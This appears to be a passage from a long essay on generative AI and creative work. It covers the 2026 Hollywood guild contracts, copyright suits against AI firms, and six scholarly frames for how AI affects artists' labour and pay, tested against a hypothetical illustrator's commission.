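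Under this clause, a studio would not have to tell the guild if it trained its own model on its own scripts or gave scripts to a sister company. Even when a licence meets all the conditions, writers can't block it and have no guaranteed share of the money. The two sides only have to discuss remuneration "if any". The summary also mentions films and programmes made from the scripts, while the clause refers only to "literary material". The guild states that the memorandum prevails where the two differ.

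The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light on language about artificial intelligence" and predicted that the issue would get harder over the four years before the contract expires. The vote count doesn't show how many of the 456 opponents agreed with that criticism.

The guild's answer was largely that the health fund took priority. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that negotiators accepted a four-year term, instead of the usual three, to get the increases the fund needed. The guild expects at least $321 million in extra contributions, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The fund was in trouble because healthcare costs had soared and there were fewer jobs, which left more writers relying on extended coverage. A writer with no work this year may reasonably care more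 about health insurance than about licensing old scripts. But the guild will probably have to wait until 2030 to bargain for a share of licensing income across the industry.

Some of the guild's efforts don't need the companies' agreement. On its AI page, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the guild tells members to refuse if a studio asks to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting. Writers pitch aloud and unpaid, and the guild regards a transcript as free written work. In December 2024 the guild also asked the heads of seven large studios and streaming companies, in a letter, to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. It needed their help partly because the studios own most of the copyrights.

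### Copies of actors

Actors face a problem that writers don't, because a studio can use AI to copy an actor's face and voice. A computer-generated copy of a particular performer is called a digital replica. SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for replicas in 2023, and its 2026 film and television contract closes several gaps in them. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) reproduces the union's descriptions of the changes.

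| What the studio does | Before | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a replica from film footage, without scanning the actor | The contract did not spell out the actor's protection | The actor has the same protection as after a scan |
| Uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Uses a replica that somebody else made | Consent needed, with pay open to negotiation | Pay of at least the rate for a day's acting, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
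| Alters a performance to match the script | No extra consent needed, and the studio might point to a later script | Only a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene counts |

Residuals are payments that performers receive when companies reuse their work. The guaranteed minimum probably matters most to actors with little bargaining power, since a star can negotiate a far higher fee for a replica.

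The contract also protects the union's ability to strike. A studio can't use a replica during a strike if the replica requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this protection, a studio with a library of replicas could keep producing new performances while the actors were on strike, whereas record companies in 1942 could release only what musicians had already played.

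Other changes are more modest. A producer who wants to scan a performer must now have a business reason, but doesn't have to volunteer it. A producer who transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for how that company treats it, unless the union approves the company's finances and the company accepts the same obligations.

### Performers who don't exist

The most contested terms concern "synthetics", such as Tilly Norwood, which imitate human actors without copying an identifiable one. The contract defines a synthetic as something made with generative AI that convincingly looks like a human performer, in a role the producer has hired no one to play. The definition excludes anything recognisable as a real performer or voiced by a human, so a computer-generated face with a voice actor behind it would not count.

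The 2023 contract already required producers to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to use a synthetic. The new contract adds a principle "strongly favoring human performances". Producers also state that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If a producer wants a synthetic because a scene is dangerous, the union can ask why a replica of a paid actor wouldn't do.

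If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides it. The damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned.

Many people had expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", that would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay an actor's wage into a fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not accept this because they regarded their use of synthetic performers as still hypothetical.

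Suppose an actor would cost $20,000 and a synthetic performer almost nothing. The Tilly Tax would remove the $20,000 saving every time. Under the actual contract, the producer has to estimate the chance of losing in arbitration and the likely damages. If there is a one-in-four chance of paying $60,000, the expected penalty is $15,000, so the synthetic still looks cheaper. If the chance is one in two, the expected penalty rises to $30,000, and hiring the actor makes more sense.

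That chance is hard to estimate because the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined, TheWrap reports. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, considers this useful, saying "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a delay that a producer with a shooting schedule would want to avoid. His argument is plausible for the first few cases, but once arbitrators have ruled on some, producers will know which uses are safe, and the deterrent will depend on those rulings.

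Some actors consider anything short of a ban on synthetic performers a failure by their union, according to an article quoted in FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. RedShark News reports that the union's leaders reply that the new rules will limit them to a few unusual cases. In TheWrap's view, no union could have negotiated a ban. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledges that many members fear that working-class actors will lose jobs if studios adopt the technology widely.

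Members ratified the contract on 4 June, with 91.42 percent of returned ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But only about 19 percent of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so about 17 percent of eligible members supported the contract and fewer than 2 percent opposed it. The vote covered the whole package, including pay and a merger of two pension plans, so the result is weak evidence of what most members think of the AI terms.

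The actors' clause on AI training is nearly the same as the writers'. Producers must give notice when they sell an outside company the right to train a public AI system on performances, and must discuss payment, "if any", but neither union won a right to refuse.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

People who own their copyrights have sued over AI training. In the United States, the central issue is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other things.

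In January 2023, the visual artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt over image generators. That October, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims. According to Fenwick's *Artists' Copyright Claim Against Stability AI Moves Forward*, he let the artists pursue their claim that training on copyrighted pictures was itself infringement. He doubted a broader claim that every picture a model produces must infringe because the model was trained on copyrighted pictures.

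The artists revised their complaint, adding seven more artists and another company, Runway. In August 2024 Orrick let their copyright claims proceed, including a theory that distributing the model amounts to distributing their pictures. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, Orrick noted that this theory depended on whether the AI systems contained the pictures in some form, which he would consider later. At that stage, a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed if the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that the order didn't mean the artists had won, "only" that "we get to start".

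The artists' copyright lawsuit against AI companies is still far from over. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) reported in February that Judge Orrick had moved a key hearing from November 2026 to February 2027 at the artists' request. On 28 September 2026, he granted them another extension, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

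At that hearing, Orrick will consider whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial and whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger group of artists. As of December 2026, he has not ruled on whether training the image generators was fair use or whether the models contain copies of the artists' work, and no artist has won damages. The case has so far established that the artists' arguments deserve a full hearing.

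### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

A group of authors got much further against Anthropic, but they lost on the issue most writers care about. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use. The authors had argued that training would lead to "an explosion of works" competing with theirs. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains that Alsup held that copyright law doesn't recognise competition from non-infringing outputs as a harm. The main economic complaint behind the threat framing therefore failed as a legal argument in this case.

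Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, including some it had decided not to use for training. Alsup was very sceptical that this could be fair use and sent the matter to trial. He then let the authors represent a much larger group whose books were in the pirated collections. Anthropic told him the damages could "kill the entire company", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*.

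Anthropic and the authors suing it settled for $1.5 billion before trial. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026, with about $101.5 million set aside for the authors' lawyers. Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing* cites an Authors Guild figure of about $3,000 per book. At that rate, the settlement would cover roughly half a million books.

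The settlement compensates authors for how Anthropic obtained and kept their books, not for training on them. It sets no price for training and doesn't require AI companies to ask permission in future. Because the case settled, no jury decided the damages for the pirated library. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book could train on all of them and pay authors nothing more. Novelists who object to training without consent got the same substantial payment as those who object to piracy, but their objection to training failed.

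Alsup's ruling on training doesn't bind other judges, and several are still considering the issue. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that another group of authors, who lost to Meta on fair use, asked permission to appeal because courts had already reached different conclusions. In music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *I Can't Get An Answer*. Some authors who left the $1.5 billion settlement are suing on their own, and Anthropic argues that they waited too long to sue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

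In October 2026 the WGA, SAG-AFTRA and unions for directors and musicians filed a brief supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. If courts decide that AI training needs permission, studios' licenses will be worth more, and the unions will have more reason to demand a share of the income.

### The Hardly Worried, the Heartbroken and the Hired Guns

Contracts and lawsuits are easier to win when the people affected want the same thing. Ravenelle and colleagues interviewed 50 creative workers about AI and found that they often wanted different things. Their article, *AI is Taking Over the World* (*Work and Occupations*, April 2026), sorts the workers into three types.

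- The "Hardly Worried" think that something about their own position protects them from AI's harmful effects.
- The "Heartbroken" fear that they are about to lose a career they love.
- The "Hired Guns" often know the risks but see training AI, or helping companies adopt it, as fast and easy money or a new line of work.

These are what sociologists call ideal types, simplified patterns that real people resemble to varying degrees. Fifty interviews can't establish how common each type is, but they do show that people in similar jobs can see their interests quite differently, depending on how they imagine AI developing.

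If a writers' group asked its members to refuse paid work training AI, such as writing model answers or correcting a model's drafts, the Heartbroken would probably agree. The Hardly Worried might see no reason to give up their time for a problem they don't expect to have. The Hired Guns would lose income. If an AI company needs 50 writers and 950 out of 1,000 refuse, it can still hire the other 50, so a boycott with 95 percent support would fail.

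Taking AI training work can also make sense for each Hired Gun individually. A writer who turns it down loses the fee, and someone else trains the model anyway. Ravenelle and colleagues conclude that organisers may have to deal with financial inequality as well as conflicting views of AI. Appeals to solidarity are unlikely to persuade someone who needs the money for rent. A union that bargained for better pay and conditions in AI training work might attract some Hired Guns, but it might alienate members who want that work to stop.

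### Why most freelancers have no contract like Hollywood's

Creative workers who move from job to job can still be covered by a union contract. Screenwriters and actors change employers often, but a studio employs them for each job, and the large studios negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. A single agreement can therefore set minimum terms across much of the industry. IATSE, the union for film crews, has also bargained over AI on behalf of about 50,000 people in the United States and Canada, according to a2ru's *Creative Labor Issues for Arts Graduates* (2026).

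An illustrator might work for thirty clients in a year, including a magazine, a bakery and several people commissioning pet portraits. No organisation could negotiate on behalf of all these clients. American labour law also gives employees, but not independent contractors, the right to bargain collectively. If self-employed illustrators agreed on a minimum fee, they could face accusations of price-fixing, because competition law generally treats them as separate businesses.

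Katell and colleagues point out that in Britain, too, freelancers in the creative industries lack the legal protection that employees have. According to the preprint *Creative Labour and Artificial Intelligence*, who gains from AI and who loses depends partly on workers' contracts, the kind of automation and the way work is organised. The same software can therefore affect two equally skilled people very differently if their contracts differ.

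A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can do some of what a union does. The settlement with Anthropic paid authors who had never met or agreed on a strategy. But it could compensate them only for something the company had already done, and only because that act was arguably illegal. It couldn't set a minimum fee for next year's book covers or stop a client from asking an illustrator to redraw an AI picture.

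Legislation could help freelancers without requiring them to organise client by client. The WGA has supported a California bill that would require AI developers to tell copyright owners how they used the owners' work in training. A federal bill it endorsed would make developers disclose every copyrighted work in their training data. Neither bill would by itself require consent or payment. But freelancers need to know that a company used their work before they can object, sue or ask for a fee, and many have no reliable way to find out.

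## How scholars describe generative AI in creative work instead

Suppose a publisher emails a freelance illustrator an AI-generated sketch for a book cover and asks her to finish it. She normally charges £600 for a cover, which takes her four hours to plan and eight to draw. The publisher offers £300 because the sketch already settles the composition. She has no union contract, so she has to decide alone what to do. The prices and hours are invented, but the request is common. Clients had asked 36 percent of the illustrators in the 2026 British survey to copy, alter or redraw an AI image.

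Neither the "tool" frame nor the "threat" frame describes the illustrator's position well. The publisher is the one using the tool, while she takes the pay cut. The idea that AI is about to destroy her profession doesn't explain why the publisher still needs her. Scholars have proposed at least six other descriptions of generative AI. Three begin with the technology and three with the work, and they offer different explanations for the £300 she lost.

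### An artistic medium

In *Art and the science of generative AI*, Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues (2023) call generative AI "a new medium with its own distinct affordances". An affordance is something a material or device lets a person do. Oil paint, for example, dries slowly, so a painter can blend it for hours. A generative model can produce hundreds of images a minute, but artists have found it hard to get an unusual style out of one.

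Epstein and colleagues draw on the history of earlier technologies. Photography largely replaced portrait painting, but it also freed other painters from realism and helped bring about Impressionism. Digital sampling, which critics called the end of music, helped create hip hop. Epstein and colleagues expect generative AI to threaten existing jobs in the short term and make new kinds of creative work possible later. They name illustration among the jobs it could displace. They also think employment among artists could rise while average wages fall, because easier methods would let more people work as artists.

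The idea of AI as a medium helps explain why some artists enjoy a model's mistakes. For *AI-Experiment* (2026), a computer scientist trained a model on the paintings of the artist Hans Furer, who then painted the generated images on canvas. Furer usually painted plain backgrounds, but the model filled them with crowded patterns. A computer scientist would call this a hallucination, but Furer found it creative and began to experiment with wild backgrounds in later paintings. This is one artist's experience, reported by the people who ran the project, but some choreographers use a model's glitches in a similar way.

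Furer supplied the training data and made the final paintings, but the illustrator did the equivalent of neither, because she receives a composition that someone else chose. She lacks what the longer version of Epstein and colleagues' article calls meaningful human control, an idea the artist Memo Akten adapted from debates about autonomous weapons. A person has such control over a generative system if it can carry out their intentions, lets them explore when they have no fixed goal, and is predictable enough for them to learn what their actions will produce. The illustrator can't explore with a finished sketch, so on this account she should ask for the freedom to change the composition, and the fee is secondary.

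That is also the account's main weakness. A new art form can flourish while the people who practised the old one go broke, and Epstein and colleagues don't estimate how long the short term will last or whether displaced illustrators will get any of the new work. They call for research on these questions and point out that widespread adoption isn't inevitable. Two of the 14 authors disclose that they worked for Adobe, and three that they had tested models for OpenAI. The article doesn't read as promotion, since it predicts job losses among Adobe's customers, but its optimism about the long run rests on analogies.

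### A cultural and social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that people are wrong to think of the models as intelligent agents.

A cultural technology, such as writing, gives people access to what others have thought or made. A social technology, such as a market, condenses information so that many people can coordinate. A buyer who knows the price of copper doesn't need to know about mine strikes or demand for wiring, because the price already reflects them, though it loses most of the detail. Farrell and colleagues think a model does something similar with text and pictures. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. By the same reasoning, the publisher who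 generated the sketch was dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier illustrators, without paying any of them.

People who produce information and people who distribute it depend on each other, but producers want cheap distribution and distributors want cheap material. Writers and publishers have had this conflict for centuries. Farrell and colleagues think large models make it worse, because a few companies own systems that can process nearly everything at once and may keep most of the gains.

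The account fits workers who use AI and still demand payment for training data. A novelist can depend on a publisher and argue with it about royalties, and nobody finds this inconsistent. The Chinese digital painters were in much the same position: they came to like using AI, but their concern about copyright stayed high. On this account, the illustrator's fee fell because the publisher has nearly free access to other people's decisions about composition. This suggests that she needs an institution, such as a collective licence, more than a better attitude to software. Farrell and colleagues don't design such an institution, but they observe that libel law and deposit insurance came from long efforts by people inside and outside the industries involved.

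The most serious objection to the comparison with libraries is that it now sounds too modest. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "very far" from the human ability to build and revise models of the world, and that making large models bigger wouldn't turn them into agents. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the week in November 2026 when an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof, found in no library, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

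Defenders could reply that new results often come from recombining old ones, and that markets also produce prices that nobody knew beforehand. A follow-up to the article, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but it appeared six months before that proof. The description of what models can do has aged badly, while the economic argument has held up better because it depends on where the training data came from and who owns the model. A more capable model would make it easier for its owner to keep the gains.

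### A "normal" technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will absorb AI over decades, as they did those technologies, and will stay in control of it, not that its effects will be small.

Some scholars distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains from electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Similarly, a survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

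Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what they want from AI and checking the results. The advertising staff who gave ChatGPT a role, set limits and reworked its drafts were already doing this. The prediction also fits the tasks in the illustrator's case, but it doesn't cover who does them. The publisher has taken over specifying what is wanted, and the illustrator corrects the hands.

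The account also fits creative work less well than most of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons for slow adoption, safety and the difficulty of reorganising institutions. A bad book cover injures nobody, so no regulator has to approve one. A publisher can also replace a freelancer without reorganising, by not sending her the next commission. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention copywriters and translators as exceptions who have already lost many jobs.

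### Testing "normal" against 2026

AI's abilities have advanced faster than the word "normal" suggests. Agents can now complete many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, after failing nearly all of them a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that few real-world intellectual tasks would be like chess, where AI far outperforms people. Research mathematics is now a strong candidate for such a task. Bauschard also mentions a historian who took 22 minutes to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook using an OpenAI model.

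But their thesis is mainly about AI's effects on society, which can lag behind its abilities. Narayanan's example is programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all code. AI now does so at many companies, and they still need engineers. Narayanan thinks that AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will do the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

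Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival view that such a discontinuity will happen within a few years and transform the world soon afterwards. Williams warns against dismissing this view, since many well-informed people take it seriously. The "unless and until" condition makes Narayanan's position honest but hard to refute, because any sufficiently sudden change would count as the exception.

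*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show AI is the same sort of thing as electricity. The essay does concede that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

An average across the whole labour market is a poor guide to an illustrator's prospects. American artists' earnings hadn't collapsed by 2024, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but demand on freelance platforms fell within months of new models appearing. AI can spread slowly through hospitals and banks while it quickly takes over cheap book covers. "Decades" may therefore be a fair forecast for the economy but a poor basis for planning a career in illustration. Accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't rule out helping illustrators,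 either. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that their argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms, including the displacement of workers.

### Separating planning from execution

Accounts that start from the work are less concerned with what a model is. The oldest is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), written long before generative AI by Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith before becoming a publisher. The book founded labour-process theory, the study of how employers turn the time they pay for into work.

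Braverman began with the engineer Frederick Taylor, who advised factory managers that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". Taylor wanted managers to study how skilled workers did a job, plan it themselves and hand out instructions. Braverman argued that separating planning from execution gave managers control, since workers who no longer understood the whole job couldn't easily dispute how long it should take. It also saved money. When one craftsman does everything, the employer pays a craftsman's rate even for the simple parts. Once managers divide the job, they can pay less for those parts.

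The book cover fits this closely, because the publisher planned it with a model's help and left the illustrator to execute it. At her usual rate of £50 an hour, removing four hours of planning should reduce the fee from £600 to £400. The publisher offers £300, which is £37.50 an hour for the remaining eight hours. If she needs two more hours to fix the sketch's perspective and make it match the story, she earns £30 an hour. The time the sketch saves explains only £200 of the cut. More people can finish a sketch than can invent a good cover, so she has less bargaining power, which accounts for the other £100.

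Matteo Pasquinelli applies this line of thought to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He argues that AI developed by imitating how people organise work, rather than how brains function. One of his examples is the mathematician Charles Babbage, who studied a French project that had divided the preparation of mathematical tables into steps so simple that clerks only had to add and subtract. Babbage then designed a calculating machine that could do the clerks' work.

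Generative models complicate this history. No manager had to break drawing down into steps, because a model learns from finished pictures. Economists used to think creative workers were fairly safe because nobody could write down the rules of their work, and Tsao and colleagues still make written-down knowledge central to their model of which creative fields adopt AI. But an image model can produce a usable composition without anyone having stated the rules of composition.

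Labour-process theory explains why the brand writer found it demeaning when her agency made her edit AI text. She was still writing, but someone else had decided what the text would contain. The theory also explains why two people can feel differently about the same software. The hobbyist who sketches by hand and lets AI fill in the base colours has kept the planning and handed over some of the execution.

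That hobbyist also supports the usual objection that Braverman made the loss of skill sound inevitable. Later researchers found that managers often left workers some autonomy because it made them more cooperative, and that workers resisted or found new skills. A professional illustrator who produces four concept drawings a day with AI does more planning than before. Braverman's defenders generally reply that he described a tendency, which workers can resist. The reply is reasonable, but it means the theory can't predict whether workers at a particular studio will lose skill. The theory is also harder to apply to freelancers, who have no manager. This matters less for the illustrator, because a client's sketch limits what she draws about as strictly as a manager's instruction card would.

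### Taking artists' labour through training data

Protesters often say that AI art is theft. In the philosophical paper *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) asks what kind of theft they could mean and sets aside several possibilities. It can't literally be a heist, because artists still have their pictures after a company copies them. Plagiarism comes closer. Models occasionally reproduce a training image, and many users imitate living artists, such as the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name became popular in prompts. But someone can use an image generator without reproducing a training image or imitating a living artist.

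What remains is the theft of labour. Goetze takes up a digital artist's comparison with bread. Robots fly to a farmer's field, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. The bakers do real work, but they have no right to the wheat. To support this, Goetze turns to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
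2. When they mix their labour with materials they are entitled to use, they own the result.
3. Artists mix their labour with ideas, stories and techniques that belong to nobody, so they own their pictures.
4. Developers used those pictures without permission, so they took what artists owned.

This differs from Marx's account of exploitation, in which workers must sell their labour to factory owners for less than the value it produces. Illustrators usually own their pencils and software, and they never sold AI companies anything.

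Goetze gives two replies to the objection that artists also learn from pictures without asking. According to this objection, if that is acceptable, training a model seems acceptable too, and if training is theft, so is most of art. One reply concerns what people expect when they share something. Someone who posts family news on Facebook expects friends to read it, but may still object when the company uses it to choose advertisements. Similarly, artists who put pictures online expected other artists to learn from them, but did not expect companies to assemble billions of images to build a product, so the companies needed to ask.

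The other reply is about scale. A person studies a limited number of pictures and draws slowly, while a model is trained on hundreds of millions or more and can produce enough to fill a market. Companies that were already rich gain at the expense of artists who often had little. Goetze adds that this injustice would continue even if artists received royalties.

The argument from scale works, but it doesn't support the charge of theft in the paper's title. If a developer licensed every picture and then flooded the market with generated images, illustrators would lose the same commissions without anything being stolen. Theft and undercutting are separate complaints with separate remedies. The argument from expectations supports the charge of theft better, though it is strongest for pictures posted before image generators became widely known. An illustrator who posts a portfolio today knows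 it may be used to train one, but she could still answer that knowing about the risk doesn't mean she consents to it.

Clarissou criticizes the artists' reaction from the left, calling it reactionary partly because it treats creative work as private property. A reader who agrees might prefer public ownership of the models to stronger copyright. Goetze's complaint about consent would still apply to a publicly owned model, but the complaint about who profits would be much weaker.

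This account explains refusals that are unrelated to the worker's own income. The illustrator who gave up Midjourney after learning how its developers had obtained pictures was declining to use other people's work. In the cover example, the publisher may be asking the illustrator to finish a picture that a model derived partly from her own earlier covers. A higher fee would make up for her lost income but would not compensate the other artists whose work is in the training data.

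### Luddism and the control of machines

People now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes technology. The journalist Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), and the media scholar Gavin Mueller, in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), return to the English textile workers who gave us the word. In 1811, stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began to break knitting frames, which their trade had used for two centuries. They objected that some employers were using the frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart, hiring people who had served no apprenticeship, and cutting rates. They often left other employers' frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

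Merchant and Mueller conclude that the Luddites were fighting over who controlled the machines and who benefited from them. Merchant draws a parallel with present-day technology companies. Mueller, a Marxist, also criticises others on the left who expect automation to liberate workers eventually, and argues that workers have good reason to slow it down.

Farrell and colleagues complain that commentators turn the debate about AI into a fight between progress and "retrograde Luddite tendencies". They use "Luddite" in its popular sense, but Merchant and Mueller would share the complaint, since the Luddites they describe were not fighting progress in general.

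Some artists have developed tactics that resemble frame-breaking. Taylor and colleagues describe "data strikes", in which people delete or withhold their work, and "data poisoning", in which they share material meant to spoil a training set. Fan fiction writers have done both, removing stories from public sites or deliberately writing sexually explicit ones. Others object to how people talk about AI. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators in November, Watters (2026) objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as "normal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology follows a fixed course, but "normal" can easily sound like advice to get used to it.

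This account explains selective refusal better than the other five. The Hollywood writers' contract gives both sides a veto over a writer's use of AI, which makes sense if the dispute is about control. Similarly, the illustrator needn't object to AI sketches as such. She might agree to work from one for £450, with the right to redraw anything, but refuse at £300.

Her difficulty is that another illustrator may accept £300. The Luddites had a similar problem and a worse one, and they lost. The government sent soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Critics can add that the old apprenticeship rules protected trained workers by keeping others out. The artists who signed Creative Commons' letter make a similar complaint, that art has favoured people with money and connections. Sympathisers can answer that defeat by soldiers doesn't make a demand unreasonable. They can also point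 out that screenwriters won some control without banning anything, although the screenwriters had a union that could strike.

### Changing the details of the commission

The accounts agree about the original case, since almost anyone would think the illustrator got a bad offer. They disagree when the details change. The publisher might have used a model whose developer had licensed every picture, or used an ordinary model but paid the full £600. Or the illustrator might have generated the sketch herself, with the same ordinary model, and kept her usual fee.

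| Account | Every training picture licensed | Full £600 fee | Illustrator generates the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | She still lacks control of the composition | She still lacks control | Little is wrong if she can steer the result |
| Cultural and social technology | Artists get a share, if the licence pays fairly | Artists in the training data still get nothing | Artists in the training data still get nothing |
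| Normal technology | Her job still changes | An easier adjustment | Ordinary adoption of a new technology |
| Labour process | Planning and execution are still separate | Still separate, but better paid | She has both again |
| Extraction of labour | No theft, though the unfair competition remains | The theft remains | She now benefits from the theft |
| Luddism | She still had no say in the terms | Better, if she could have refused | Acceptable if nobody forced her |

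No single change satisfies all six accounts. Licensing artists' work would address Goetze's charge of theft, but the illustrator would still be finishing someone else's idea for £300. If she generates the sketch herself, she regains control but uses other artists' work without their consent. Real illustrators disagree about these changes too, which may be why campaigns about training data and campaigns about working conditions attract different supporters.

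### The same four words in industry and the art world

People also misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different things. In *Generative AI and creative practices*, Chow, Celis Bueno and Pereira (2026) trace how the meanings of "technology", "creativity", "skill" and "authorship" shift between artistic and industrial approaches to generative AI. In what they call the artworld, creative practice is relatively independent of economic considerations, while work in the creative industries has to both meet artistic standards and satisfy a market.

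Applied to the book cover, the difference might look like this:

| Word | What the publisher may mean | What an exhibiting artist may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software that shortens production | A material to explore, or the subject of the work |
| Creativity | Fresh ideas that suit the brief and the readers | An original vision, whether or not it sells |
| Skill | Delivering a usable cover on time | Craft and judgement developed over years |
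| Authorship | Who holds the rights and gets the credit | Whose intentions the picture expresses |

If the publisher says that the sketch "takes care of the creative part", it may mean only that nobody has to think of an idea for the cover, but the illustrator may hear that her contribution is mechanical. Both could then agree that "AI saves time without harming creativity" and mean incompatible things by it. This is a problem for surveys that ask both designers and painters about such statements. Many illustrators also do both commercial and personal work, selling covers and exhibiting their own prints.

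The two sets of meanings don't have equal influence. *Generative AI and Creative Work* notes that the economic incentives around AI affect how people perceive artistic creation, so the industrial meanings may spread simply because companies have more money to publicise them.

In an earlier article, two of the same researchers and a co-author suggest asking where creativity is instead of what it is (Celis Bueno, Chow and Popowicz, 2024). The usual debate is over whether only humans can be creative or machines will be too, given enough data and computing power. The researchers locate creativity in relations between people, technologies and social arrangements, without privileging either the user or the algorithm. For the cover, that would include the artists in the training data, the publisher who chose one sketch out of many, and the illustrator who made it work.

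This probably describes more accurately how the cover was made, but it doesn't settle how to divide £600. Spreading agency so widely could even help a company that wants no one in particular to be responsible. Agreeing on vocabulary wouldn't give the illustrator more bargaining power either, though it might keep her from accepting a job under a misunderstanding.

### In defence of the word "tool"

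Several of these scholars call generative AI a tool themselves. Epstein and colleagues do so to avoid calling it an artist. Chatbots refer to themselves as "I", which encourages people to think software has intentions. People may then give less credit to the artists whose work the software depends on, and may blame the machine for harm that its developers caused. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool to stress that people can and should stay in control of it. These scholars use the word to keep responsibility with people, including developers, whereas a software company may use it to pass responsibility to its customers.

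The word also matches how some artists work. *The Prompt Artists* (2023), a study based on interviews with artists who use a large image model, cites Hertzmann's comparison with the camera, a tool that makes the art of photography possible. It also cites a description of the AI artist as a *bricoleur*, someone who develops ideas by playing with whatever tools and techniques are at hand. Furer and the ghostwriter with the duckling both fit that description.

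These people chose AI, and it would be condescending to tell them that they have misunderstood their own work. They are not isolated cases, since some American artists in the surveys saw AI as purely positive and many photographers used it to clean up backgrounds, although using it doesn't prove that they were free from pressure. These artists may not be typical, however, because most of the 378 visual artists in a more recent survey never used AI at work.

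People can call something a tool without claiming that it is neutral, which Feenberg treats as a separate question. The Luddites' knitting frames were tools owned by employers, who decided what to make with them and what to pay. Likewise, an image generator can be a tool that a company built from other people's pictures and that a publisher uses to lower a fee. People who use the tool framing go wrong when they add that the effects depend only on the person using the tool.

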